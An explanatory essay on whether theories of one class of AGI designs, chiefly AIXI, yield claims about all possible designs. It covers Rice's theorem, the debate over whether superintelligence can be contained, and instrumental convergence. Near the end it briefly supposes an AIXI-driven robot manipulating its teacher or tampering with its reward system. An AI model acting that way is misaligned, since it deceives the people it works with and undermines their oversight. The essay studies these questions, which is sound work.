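# Can a theory of one class of AGI designs tell us about all possible designs?

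## What does the question mean, and how did it arise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. Researchers have proposed very different ways of building it, and a few of the proposals are precise enough to prove theorems about. In April 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang disagreed about whether such theorems reveal anything about systems with other designs. Their exchange of letters appeared online as the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Wang, a researcher at Temple University, was building his own reasoning system.

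Muehlhauser began with a recommendation from *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a paper he had written with Anna Salamon. The paper reviewed the case that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled version of that process could destroy everything people value. It recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang disagreed, first because the recommendation assumed a speculative picture of what people would build. He advised the institute to study a wider range of projects "rather than to generalize from a few". Muehlhauser answered that his notion of AGI was broader than Wang's. Wang objected that a notion covering too many approaches may support no useful conclusion. He thought almost everything Muehlhauser had said about one design, AIXI, was "hardly relevant to NARS",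 another design, or to most other AGI projects.

AIXI is a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to learn from experience when it has too little knowledge and computing power for the problems it faces. His definition of intelligence requires a system to work under this shortage, a condition he calls the "assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources" (AIKR). AIXI does not satisfy the assumption, so by Wang's definition it is not intelligent at all.

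Wang's suspicion that the institute reasoned from AIXI had some basis. Three months earlier, in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser had told Ben Goertzel, another AGI builder, that he would program a machine to model reality with computable approximations of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI extends. But he did not argue to Wang that NARS resembles AIXI. He and Salamon had defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to one's preferences, and both kinds of system would fit that definition if anyone got them to work. He added that a very broad range of such systems, including those under AIKR, would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. So the two men disagreed about whether the systems in a class broad enough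 to include both AIXI and NARS have anything in common worth knowing.

### AGI, designs and theories

Part of the disagreement was about the word "general". Wang's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which he last updated in February 2026, describes several readings. Some researchers mean that a system can solve every problem humans can solve, and they tend to regard large language models as the right path. On another reading, the system can solve every computable problem, which is roughly why AIXI counts as general. NARS counts as general in a weaker sense, because it can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes the human reading measurable by testing systems in ten cognitive domains against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

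There is still no agreed definition of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. George Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that some older definitions of AGI were met several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

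This matters because "all possible designs" needs a boundary. Wang's boundary excludes AIXI, while Muehlhauser's includes both AIXI and the designs Wang accepts. The wider boundary is more useful for asking how widely a theory applies, because it doesn't settle the answer in advance. The *design space* is therefore the set of all possible designs for generally intelligent systems, including designs that nobody could ever build.

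A *design* specifies how an AI system takes in information, learns and chooses actions. An architecture is only the part of a design that specifies how the components are arranged. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car assembly line. The line requires the axle to go on before the wheel, and the wheel before its bolts, but it leaves open whether a worker tightens the bolts one after another or a robot tightens them all at once. Similarly, two AI systems can both pass from perception to inference to action to updating but do quite different things at each stage.

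A *class of designs* contains all the designs that share a stated structure or satisfy a stated set of assumptions. In a formal theory of a class, researchers state the assumptions mathematically and derive theorems from them. The theorems hold for every design in the class but may not hold for designs outside it. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface but to more than that on a globe.

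A theorem can also apply approximately to a system that violates its assumptions, if that system is close to one that satisfies them. The angles of a small triangle on a globe, for example, add up to almost 180 degrees. Muehlhauser relied on this idea in his discussion with Goertzel when he called Bayesian probability theory an ideal that finite beings can approximate. Wang denied that theorems about AIXI apply to NARS in either way. NARS violates AIXI's assumptions, and he said explicitly that it does not approximate AIXI.

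Researchers still have little mathematics for settling such disputes in general. According to de los Riscos and colleagues, most existing theories give results that hold only within their own formulation, such as a proof that a certain learning procedure converges. They also say that no formal framework yet lets researchers compare AGI architectures or translate one into another. They propose to build one, with AIXI among their case studies, but their working paper mostly covers the architectural layer.

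### Four kinds of general claim

The question has no single answer because people make at least four kinds of claim about all designs, and different evidence bears on each.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one possible design has the property | A proof that no design can have it |
| Limit | No design does better than a stated level on a stated measure | One design that does better |
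| Requirement | Every design that reaches a stated level of performance has the property | One design that reaches the level without it |
| Frequency | Most designs, or most of those people are likely to build, have the property | Under the stated weighting, most designs turn out to lack it |

"Some birds cannot fly" is an existence claim, so a single penguin is enough to prove it. In AI, the best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Goertzel quotes in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). According to the thesis, nearly every pairing of a level of intelligence with a final goal is possible in principle. This is true if, for nearly every such pairing, at least one possible design has it, regardless of how many designs do or whether anyone will build one.

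AIXI may set a limit on how well any design can perform, even if nobody can build it, just as no road between two towns can be shorter than the straight line between them, even if nobody can drive that line. According to a chapter from the publisher Manning, Shane Legg argued in his 2008 doctoral dissertation that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments, and he proposed measuring this by expected reward across all computable environments. AIXI is the optimal solution to that measure, according to *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022). If so, neither NARS nor any other design can score higher, whether or not it works like AIXI. Wang's remark can therefore be right about how AIXI reasons while his own system is still subject to that limit. He could reply that the measure is a poor one, but that is a different objection.

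Such claims depend heavily on the measure used. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the "No Free Lunch" theorem states that no single algorithm can perform optimally across all problems. LeCun and his co-authors use it against definitions of AGI as truly general. The theorem is consistent with the optimality of AIXI, despite appearing to contradict it, because Legg's measure gives simple environments more weight and the theorem assumes no such weighting.

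A requirement claim is a claim that anything that achieves a certain result must have a certain property. For example, every boat that floats, whatever its shape or material, displaces its own weight of water. Wang made a requirement claim about AGI when he wrote that "an AGI will necessarily be adaptive", by which he meant that the goals it pursues will keep changing with its experience. But he defines intelligence as adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources, so the necessity comes partly from his definition. A requirement claim can be informative only if it defines the level of performance without mentioning the property.

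Claims about frequency are the easiest to misread, because they depend on which population is counted. "Most mushrooms are good to eat" is true of the mushrooms in a supermarket but false of the species in a forest. Goertzel recalled a class at Rutgers University in 2010 at which Salamon, a guest lecturer, said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Asked why, she argued that a mind picked at random from "mind space" has effectively no chance of being friendly to humans, though this is Goertzel's recollection and Muehlhauser did not vouch for it. Goertzel answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind, and that he and others meant to build one with a roughly human-like arrangement of faculties and raise it with care. Both could be right, because she was talking about possible minds and he was talking about the minds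 people intend to build. Her claim becomes a reason for alarm only with a further argument that what people build will resemble a random draw.

Separating the four kinds of claim makes it easier to see how much an objection refutes. Goertzel responded to the orthogonality thesis: "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He expected that in practice high intelligence and very stupid goals would seldom occur together. If he is right, a frequency claim is false, but Bostrom's existence claim could still be true. Similarly, a highly capable system whose goals never change would refute Wang's requirement claim, but most AGIs might still adapt their goals. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable rules out a working AIXI but does not weaken any limit that AIXI sets.

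The requirement claim that every capable design has a certain property contradicts the existence claim that some capable design lacks it, so they can't both be true. In other cases, refuting one kind of claim doesn't refute another without a separate argument, and that argument is often missing from the 2012 dialogues.

### The camps, and what they were arguing for

Hutter and Legg are theorists of universal AI. According to Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), their approach starts from agents that would be immensely intelligent if they had unrealistic amounts of computing power, and treats practical systems as specialisations of those agents.

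Wang and Goertzel, who both build particular architectures, disagree about AIXI. Goertzel thinks that even a version with bounded running time and program length is completely infeasible, but that it "gives a way of thinking about practical AGI algorithms" (*The General Theory of General Intelligence*, 2021). In OpenCog, his own design, the component that learns small programs already preferred simple ones, and he told Muehlhauser that Solomonoff's theory motivated this preference. Evidently, ideas from work on one class of designs can influence another class even if the theorems don't apply to it.

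Early AI safety theorists, including Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Steve Omohundro, wanted conclusions that would hold across designs. Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would share certain "basic drives". Wang thought Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" approach had serious conceptual problems.

Other researchers study trained neural networks, whose abilities come mostly from fitting large amounts of data. The 2022 paper on exploration, which comes from this group, treats top-down definitions such as AIXI as useful sounding boards that "suggest no tractable path to what they describe". The 2012 dialogues were about other designs, but Wang dates the rise of deep learning to that same year, and his survey now lists ChatGPT as one of thirteen representative AGI projects. ChatGPT represents all large language models in the survey because he considers them similar enough at that level of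 description. The survey also puts AIXI and NARS in the same category, because both start from general principles and rely on a single core technique. Wang warns that projects in one category can still differ a good deal, and he has called these two designs "fundamentally different", so how alike two designs are depends on the criteria used to classify them.

For Muehlhauser and Wang, the practical question was whether safety work can begin before anyone knows how an AGI will be designed. Muehlhauser thought it could, and had listed open problems, most of which he thought do not require knowing how to build an AGI. One was to find out what humans want, which requires philosophy and methods of extracting coherent preferences from people. Wang thought that someone who does not know how to build an AGI has no chance of knowing how to make it safe. He expected an AGI's behaviour to depend as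 much on its upbringing as on its design, and thought people would learn how to educate such systems mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs".

Wang's position is less cautious than it looks. He wrote that too little was known for any sure conclusion, but in the same letter he wrote that there "will be no way to design a 'safe AI'" if intelligence turns out to be adaptive. That is a claim about every adaptive AGI, made before one existed, and his evidence came largely from his own class of designs. Muehlhauser's aims required claims of different strengths. Research into human preferences hardly depends on the AGI's design, and a warning that a dangerous AGI is possible requires only that one such design could exist. His request that the field slow down its work on capabilities required at least a reason to think that the systems people were likely to build would be dangerous often enough to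 justify the delay, and Wang and Goertzel found this part of the argument weak.

Waiting for experiments does not solve the problem either. Lessons from raising one baby AGI will help with the next only if the two are alike in whatever made those lessons true. People need some theory of what the designs have in common to judge whether they are alike in that way.

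## How large is the space of possible designs, and does its size rule out general claims?

Wang thought that a notion of AGI covering too many approaches might support no useful conclusion. Four years before that exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky had quantified a similar worry in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. The essay considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, which is 125 gigabytes, or roughly what a cheap memory stick holds. Yudkowsky wrote that any universal claim about these minds has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and that any existence claim has as many chances to be true. Two to the trillionth power has about 301 billion digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

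Yudkowsky pictured human minds as a dot on a very large map of possible minds. Humans share one brain architecture, so what one person does helps predict what another will do. He thought AIs had no such shared architecture, and that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He also thought that people who believe they know what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place. He advised explaining what a particular mind does by its particular makeup, because some other possible mind has a different makeup and does something else.

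Six years later, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy dropped the upper limit on size. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), he argued that anyone who accepts materialism must accept that software could accurately simulate a human or animal mind, so all minds belong to the space of programs. A program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so there cannot be more minds than whole numbers. To show that there are infinitely many, he imagined a mind whose favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, another that prefers N + 2, and so on. If knowing one different fact is enough to make a different mind, the set of minds is countably infinite, meaning that an endless numbered list could include them all.

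Those copies are arguably one design holding different facts. Yampolskiy gave a second proof that there are infinitely many designs, using a series of minds in which the first pauses for one nanosecond after every step of its computation, the second for two nanoseconds, and so on. Both proofs work, given his premises, but they rely on minds that differ very little from one another. Generalising about designs requires knowing how much they differ, which the proofs don't show.

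### Claims that hold for any number of designs

The word "chances" suggests that each mind is an independent random trial. If each mind had a one in a trillion trillion probability of breaking some rule, then among two to the trillionth power minds, at least one would almost certainly break it. But if the rule follows from logic, that probability is zero for every mind, however many minds there are.

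Sorting gives a clean example. Take a program that has to put ten different items in order, and that can learn about them only by comparing two at a time and finding out which should come first. The ten items can arrive in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so after k comparisons the program can have received at most 2^k different sequences of answers. If two different arrival orders produced the same sequence of answers, the program would rearrange the items in the same way both times, and one of the results would be wrong. It therefore needs at least as many possible answer sequences as there are arrival orders. Twenty-one comparisons allow 2,097,152 sequences, which is too few. Twenty-two allow 4,194,304, which is enough. (Equivalently, the base-2 logarithm of 3,628,800 is about 21.8.)

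So no program of this kind can guarantee to sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons. It may finish sooner on some arrival orders, but not on all. A method called merge insertion never needs more than 22, so the limit is exact. The limit applies to programs of any length, including those that nobody has written and those that a superhuman AI might write. In the terms of the previous section, this is a limit claim, and it covers infinitely many programs although nobody has inspected more than a few.

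The bound depends on the assumption that a program gets information about the items' order only by comparing them. If the items are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a program can put each one straight into a numbered slot without making any comparisons. That program is not a counterexample, because it is outside the class the theorem covers. The theorem applies to every program in that class, however many there are.

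Even Yudkowsky's limit on size makes some universal claims true. No mind specified in a trillion bits can start out with two trillion bits of random data memorised, because random data cannot be compressed to fit. Yampolskiy also drew a general conclusion about his infinite space. He argued that some minds must be beyond full human understanding, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and there are always minds with far more. This follows if fully understanding another mind means having a separate state for each of its states, which is a demanding but clear standard.

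Yudkowsky's essay is consistent with all of this. He wrote that the space contains a mind with almost any "logically consistent property you care to imagine", and sorting ten items in 21 comparisons is not logically consistent. His argument is strongest against universal claims that rest on introspection or a handful of cases, such as the claim that any intelligent machine would get bored with repetitive work. It does not weaken claims that someone has derived. To challenge one of those, a critic has to find a bad step in the derivation or an assumption that some designs violate.

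The qualification about consistency also makes existence claims harder to establish than they look. Someone who has never seen the argument about answer sequences can imagine a program that sorts in 21 comparisons as easily as one that needs 22. Being able to imagine a mind with some property is therefore weak evidence that such a mind is possible. Either an example of such a mind or a proof that its description is consistent would settle the question.

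### Why "most designs" needs a weighting

Frequency claims have a different problem, because the count depends on how people write programs down. In most programming languages, a programmer can add lines that do nothing, so every program has infinitely many longer versions that behave identically, and a count of programs includes all of them.

This padding can determine which designs are in the majority. Suppose a computer reads 200-bit strings, runs the program at the start of each string and ignores the rest. If design A takes 100 bits to write and design B takes 110, the leftover bits can be anything, so 2^100 strings run A and only 2^90 run B, a ratio of 1,024 to one. In a language where A takes 110 bits and B takes 100, the ratio is reversed, although both designs behave as they did before.

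Even without padding, a statement about "most" members of an infinite set needs a rule for how much each member counts. For example, the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, it is half. A list with two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …) still includes every whole number eventually, but only about a third of the entries up to any late point are even.

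Salamon's claim about a mind picked at random from "mind space", as Goertzel remembered it, does not specify how likely each mind is to be picked. In a random pick from a deck of cards, each card has the same chance, but no weighting gives the same positive chance to each of infinitely many minds. One can choose a weighting that favours short programs, as the universal prior in Hutter's theory does, or one that favours designs that training tends to produce. The size of the design space gives no reason to prefer either.

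### What no procedure can decide

One fix would be to count behaviours instead of programs, grouping together all programs that behave identically. This is feasible for a finite set of simple programs but not in general, because no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. If a checker could always decide this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

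In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the right answer to every addition. For any such property, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Choose some program Q that has the property. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like Q. If T stops, the new program does whatever Q does, and so has the property. Otherwise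 it runs forever without producing anything, and so lacks it. Checking the new program for the property would therefore determine whether T stops on I.

The theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it is written. For example, anyone can check whether a program is more than a thousand lines long, or whether it stops within a million steps, by running it for that many steps.

This limit applies to Yampolskiy's own simple method for generating every mind, which goes through the whole numbers one at a time and keeps those that encode a mind. "Encodes a mind" is a behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no test for it works in every case. He suggested putting a time limit on the test. But if the test works by running the program, any time limit will exclude some of the minds in his own proof, because they pause for so long between steps that they do nothing before time runs out.

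Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) brought Rice's theorem into the debate about AI safety with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which applied the same reasoning to harm. They imagined a function that takes a program and its input and decides whether running the program will harm humans. Then they described a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then takes a harmful action. This program harms people only if the computation stops, so a function that always decided correctly would solve the halting problem. To connect this with superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any program. They concluded that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every instance. They added that, by Rice's theorem, people might not even be able to tell when a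 superintelligent machine had arrived.

The Max Planck Society, to which two of the authors belonged, publicised the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much broader claim than the one about a single algorithm. The following month, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. They wrote that people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Researchers in formal verification, the field that does this, have already proved that an operating system was correctly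 implemented.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew about formal verification, but thought it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They thought current methods could not verify a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty, because it would have to take in the state of the world. They also assumed that the machine could simulate any program, and even a single system inherits the halting problem if it runs whatever program it finds in its input. CSER replied that engineers need not build an AI that runs arbitrary programs. People could in principle work through any program with pencil and paper too, but they have reasons for the calculations they choose.

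A machine that can run any program may also be unable to act on the results. One could be built to run any program it receives but output only the word "done", which it prints if the program stops. It can simulate everything that Alfonseca and colleagues require, and it is provably harmless if computation alone does not affect the outside world, as they assume in their proof. This machine is useless, but it shows that the theorem by itself does not imply that a universal machine is unsafe or unpredictable, and that the real disagreement is about how much a system can do in the world before proofs about it become impractical.

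Their strict definition of containment also helps the proof, because it requires the control to block every program that would do harm and allow all others. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious control that allows only programs someone has proved harmless. Such a control would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones. How restrictive it would be in practice depends on how many useful programs people can prove harmless. CSER conceded that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee, and called this a great potential source of risk.

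General theorems about programs are still possible. Rice's theorem is one, since it rules out all of the infinitely many possible checkers. Undecidability matters more when someone tries to apply a theorem. If a theory covers all programs with a certain structure, an engineer can often tell from the code whether a system qualifies. But when the class is defined by behaviour, such as maximising expected reward, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system belongs to it, so people may disagree about which systems a correct theorem covers.

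### Mapping the space instead of counting it

The philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested a different approach to possible minds in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman expected many discontinuities, rather than a single divide between things with minds and things without them, or a smooth continuum. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain the differences by the kinds of "virtual machine" involved, meaning how a system's information processing is organised, as distinct from its physical parts.

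Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) added a second space, the space of requirements. A requirement here is something an animal or machine must be able to do to get by in its niche. The aim is to find out which designs meet which requirements, and what they give up to do so. One of Sloman's distinctions is between reactive systems, which respond to what they sense inside and outside themselves, and fully deliberative ones, which can construct several possible sequences of actions, compare them and choose. Many designs lie between the two.

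This kind of work produces general claims that people can test. Sloman read that a purely reactive robot could move towards a visible target but would be helpless if an obstacle got in the way. He had been teaching students for years how reactive robots can go round obstacles. One working design was enough to refute this claim about the limits of a whole class. Against the view that every mind needs a body, Sloman described a disembodied mathematician that looks for proofs, gets anxious when one begins to fail and is delighted when it succeeds. This counterexample is weaker because nobody had built the mathematician, and Sloman's evidence was that he saw nothing inconsistent in it. He also admitted that the field lacked good concepts for describing and comparing complex designs.

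Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, proposed three nested levels of intelligence. The first is choosing the best action here and now, the second adds learning throughout life, and the third adds much of the rest of what humans do, including language, self-awareness and collaboration. The levels are ideals that real systems approximate, and Rosenbloom hoped that the range of approximations would fill in much of the space. He called his list for the third level "inherently ad hoc to some degree" and said that very little is known about the space apart from what currently occupies it.

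Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), a team from biology, physics and computing, have since tried to learn something from the unoccupied parts of the space. In *Cognition spaces*, they borrowed a method that biologists use when they cannot agree on a definition, for example of life. The method is to choose a few dimensions, place known cases along them, and look at where the cases cluster and where there are none. They drew three spaces this way.

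| Space | Axes | Where known systems lie | Explanation of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids and robots made of living cells, with large voids between clusters | Evolution used few of the workable designs, and laboratories favour familiar materials and methods |
| Neural and artificial cognition | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Organisms at many levels of agency; artificial systems mostly at high computational complexity and low agency | Organisms must act to stay alive, while people can copy, pause or restart machines |
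| Pairs of humans and AI systems | Complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange | Simple tools, collaborators and closely integrated pairs | AI systems capable of rich, sustained conversation arrived only with large language models |

The paper's text gives the third space the axes listed in the table, but the diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of human feedback control.

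The second space has the most striking gap, and much of it comes from the definition of agency. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to maintain itself as an organised whole by regulating its interactions with the environment. They measure it by how much the system's expected survival depends on its own choices. A bacterium dies if it stops acting, but a chess program stays intact however badly it plays, so getting better at chess would not give it more agency. The gap reflects a real difference between organisms and existing machines, but defining agency as skill in pursuing goals would produce a different map.

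The spaces have no scale, either. The team placed systems relative to one another, so a large empty region on the diagram is not a measured fraction of anything and can't support a claim about frequency.

What a gap implies depends on its cause. If physics rules out a combination of traits, no design will ever have it, and the gap is evidence for a limit claim. If evolution just never produced the combination, engineers still might. The paper mentions both causes, as well as the limitations of current engineering, but mostly does not say how much each contributes to a given gap. It does say explicitly that the empty regions in cognition without neurons do not indicate impossible forms. In human–AI interaction, the region that combines a complex AI with rich linguistic exchange was largely empty for most of the field's history. Large language models now occupy it, so its emptiness did not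 reflect a limit on possible designs.

Solé and colleagues also propose reservoir computing as a general theory for one of their spaces. Reservoir computing began as a way of using neural networks. An input disturbs a medium with complicated dynamics of its own, the disturbance persists for a while as a record of the input, and a simple mechanism reads off a response. Researchers have since made it work in soft robotic bodies and in chemical networks inside cells. The team suggests that slime moulds and other organisms without neurons process information in the same way, but this is an interpretation, and they have not shown that every such organism must. Still, the idea has spread well beyond neural networks because it assumes only that the medium responds richly to inputs and keeps traces of them, and many materials besides neurons do that.

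## What does the theory of AIXI prove about other systems?

Hutter's theory of AIXI assumes even less about a system than reservoir computing does. It assumes only that the system takes in information and acts on an environment, so its central theorem covers NARS, ChatGPT and any other design. The theorem sets a limit on how well any of these designs can score on a measure that comes from the definition of AIXI. How much we can learn about them from the theorem depends on that measure.

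### How AIXI chooses an action

An *agent* acts repeatedly, and after each action its *environment* returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this loop with a game in which two coins are tossed repeatedly and a player guesses each time how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, zero or two may be a better guess, and the player can find that out only by playing.

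An agent's *policy* is the rule that picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far. If the agent knew its environment, it would only have to calculate the best policy. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Before there is any evidence, the *universal prior* gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the theory fixes one universal computer, the *reference machine*, in advance.

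This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, from the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth. If the program for the simple rule takes 20 bits and the program for the long formula takes 50, the simple rule starts with 2^30 (about a billion) times as much weight.

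AIXI learns by Bayesian updating, which here means discarding every program whose output disagrees with what has happened and scaling up the remaining weights so that they add up to one. If the fifth number turns out to be 58, AIXI discards the simple rule and keeps the long formula. Environments with random events need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

Finally, AIXI plans. For each action it could take now, it works out how each surviving program would respond, what its own best next action would be, and so on to the end of its lifetime. It then takes the action with the highest average total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole definition in one line:

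$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k and m | The current cycle of the loop, and the last cycle of the agent's lifetime |
| a, o and r | The action, observation and reward in the cycle shown by the subscript |
| q | A program that might be the environment |
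| U | The reference machine, which runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits, so that 2^−ℓ(q) is its weight |
| max | Choose the best action for that cycle |
| Σ over o and r | Average over the possible responses in that cycle |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a particular history, and the square brackets contain the reward still to come in that history. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent sees each response before it chooses again.

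### Why no agent can score higher

An agent's score on Legg's measure of intelligence, which he and Hutter set out in their 2007 paper, is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. For each environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it on the reference machine, and V is the policy's expected total reward in μ. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A basic learner that records which action has led to the best reward after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

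Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments, A and B, and two policies. Policy 1 earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and policy 2 earns the reverse. If the shortest program for A is 1 bit long and the shortest for B is 3 bits long, policy 1 scores 2^−1 × 1 + 2^−3 × 0 = 0.5, and policy 2 scores 2^−1 × 0 + 2^−3 × 1 = 0.125.

The score is a weighted sum of rewards across environments. Apart from a scaling factor, it equals the agent's expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to those weights. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward under those weights, so it has the highest score. In the toy case, AIXI would act like policy 1.

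This proof is short because the score was derived, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, suggested that one may regard AIXI as "optimal by construction". He compared it with the standard Bayesian way of choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates, which assumes that all rates are equally likely and maximises expected winnings. Many people call that solution optimal, although it is optimal only under that assumption.

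Defining AIXI requires choosing a reference machine, finite sets of possible actions and responses, and a rule for how much later rewards count. Given those choices, no policy has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, than the AIXI they define.

The "no policy" claim holds for every possible design, because Legg and Hutter place no restrictions on an agent's internal workings. They even allow the agent to be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

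The claim allows a trained system to do better than AIXI on many familiar tasks. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, and says that a robot controlled by it would run out of battery without a teacher. A language model has already learned from a large part of the internet. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and a model's architecture and training method together, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, they say, a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. The theory guarantees AIXI's advantage only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

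### What the limit leaves open

The limit doesn't show that capable agents resemble AIXI inside. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, even though AIXI is uncomputable. The proof uses a lookup table that lists AIXI's action for every history up to some length, after which the agent repeats one fixed action forever. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, the rewards after the first 100 cycles carry 0.95^100 of the total weight, or about 0.6%. A table for 100 cycles therefore gets within 0.006 of AIXI's score.

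Such a table would be enormous, and nobody has a practical way to fill it in. But it contains no hypotheses and does no updating or planning, so a system can score near the maximum without any of these parts of AIXI. Showing that every capable system must contain a world model or a planner would require a different theorem.

The theory doesn't determine an agent's goals either. AIXI's reward is a number from the environment, and anything can cause that number to rise. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to agents that maximise other functions of their history, with no reward signal. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough have almost the same value. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that uses the same prior and planning to minimise its reward.

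Even AIXI's own behavior is largely an open question. In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society and asked whether it would manipulate its teacher, tamper with its reward system or become friendly. He guessed at some answers, called many of the questions "essentially unexplored", and expected many of the answers to depend on AIXI's upbringing. Wang had said much the same about AGI in general, from a very different starting point.

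We also can't infer from the limit how an agent will do in any one environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time, but a yes to that note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. AIXI would die in this game, but it still has the highest average across environments because environments like this one have low weight.

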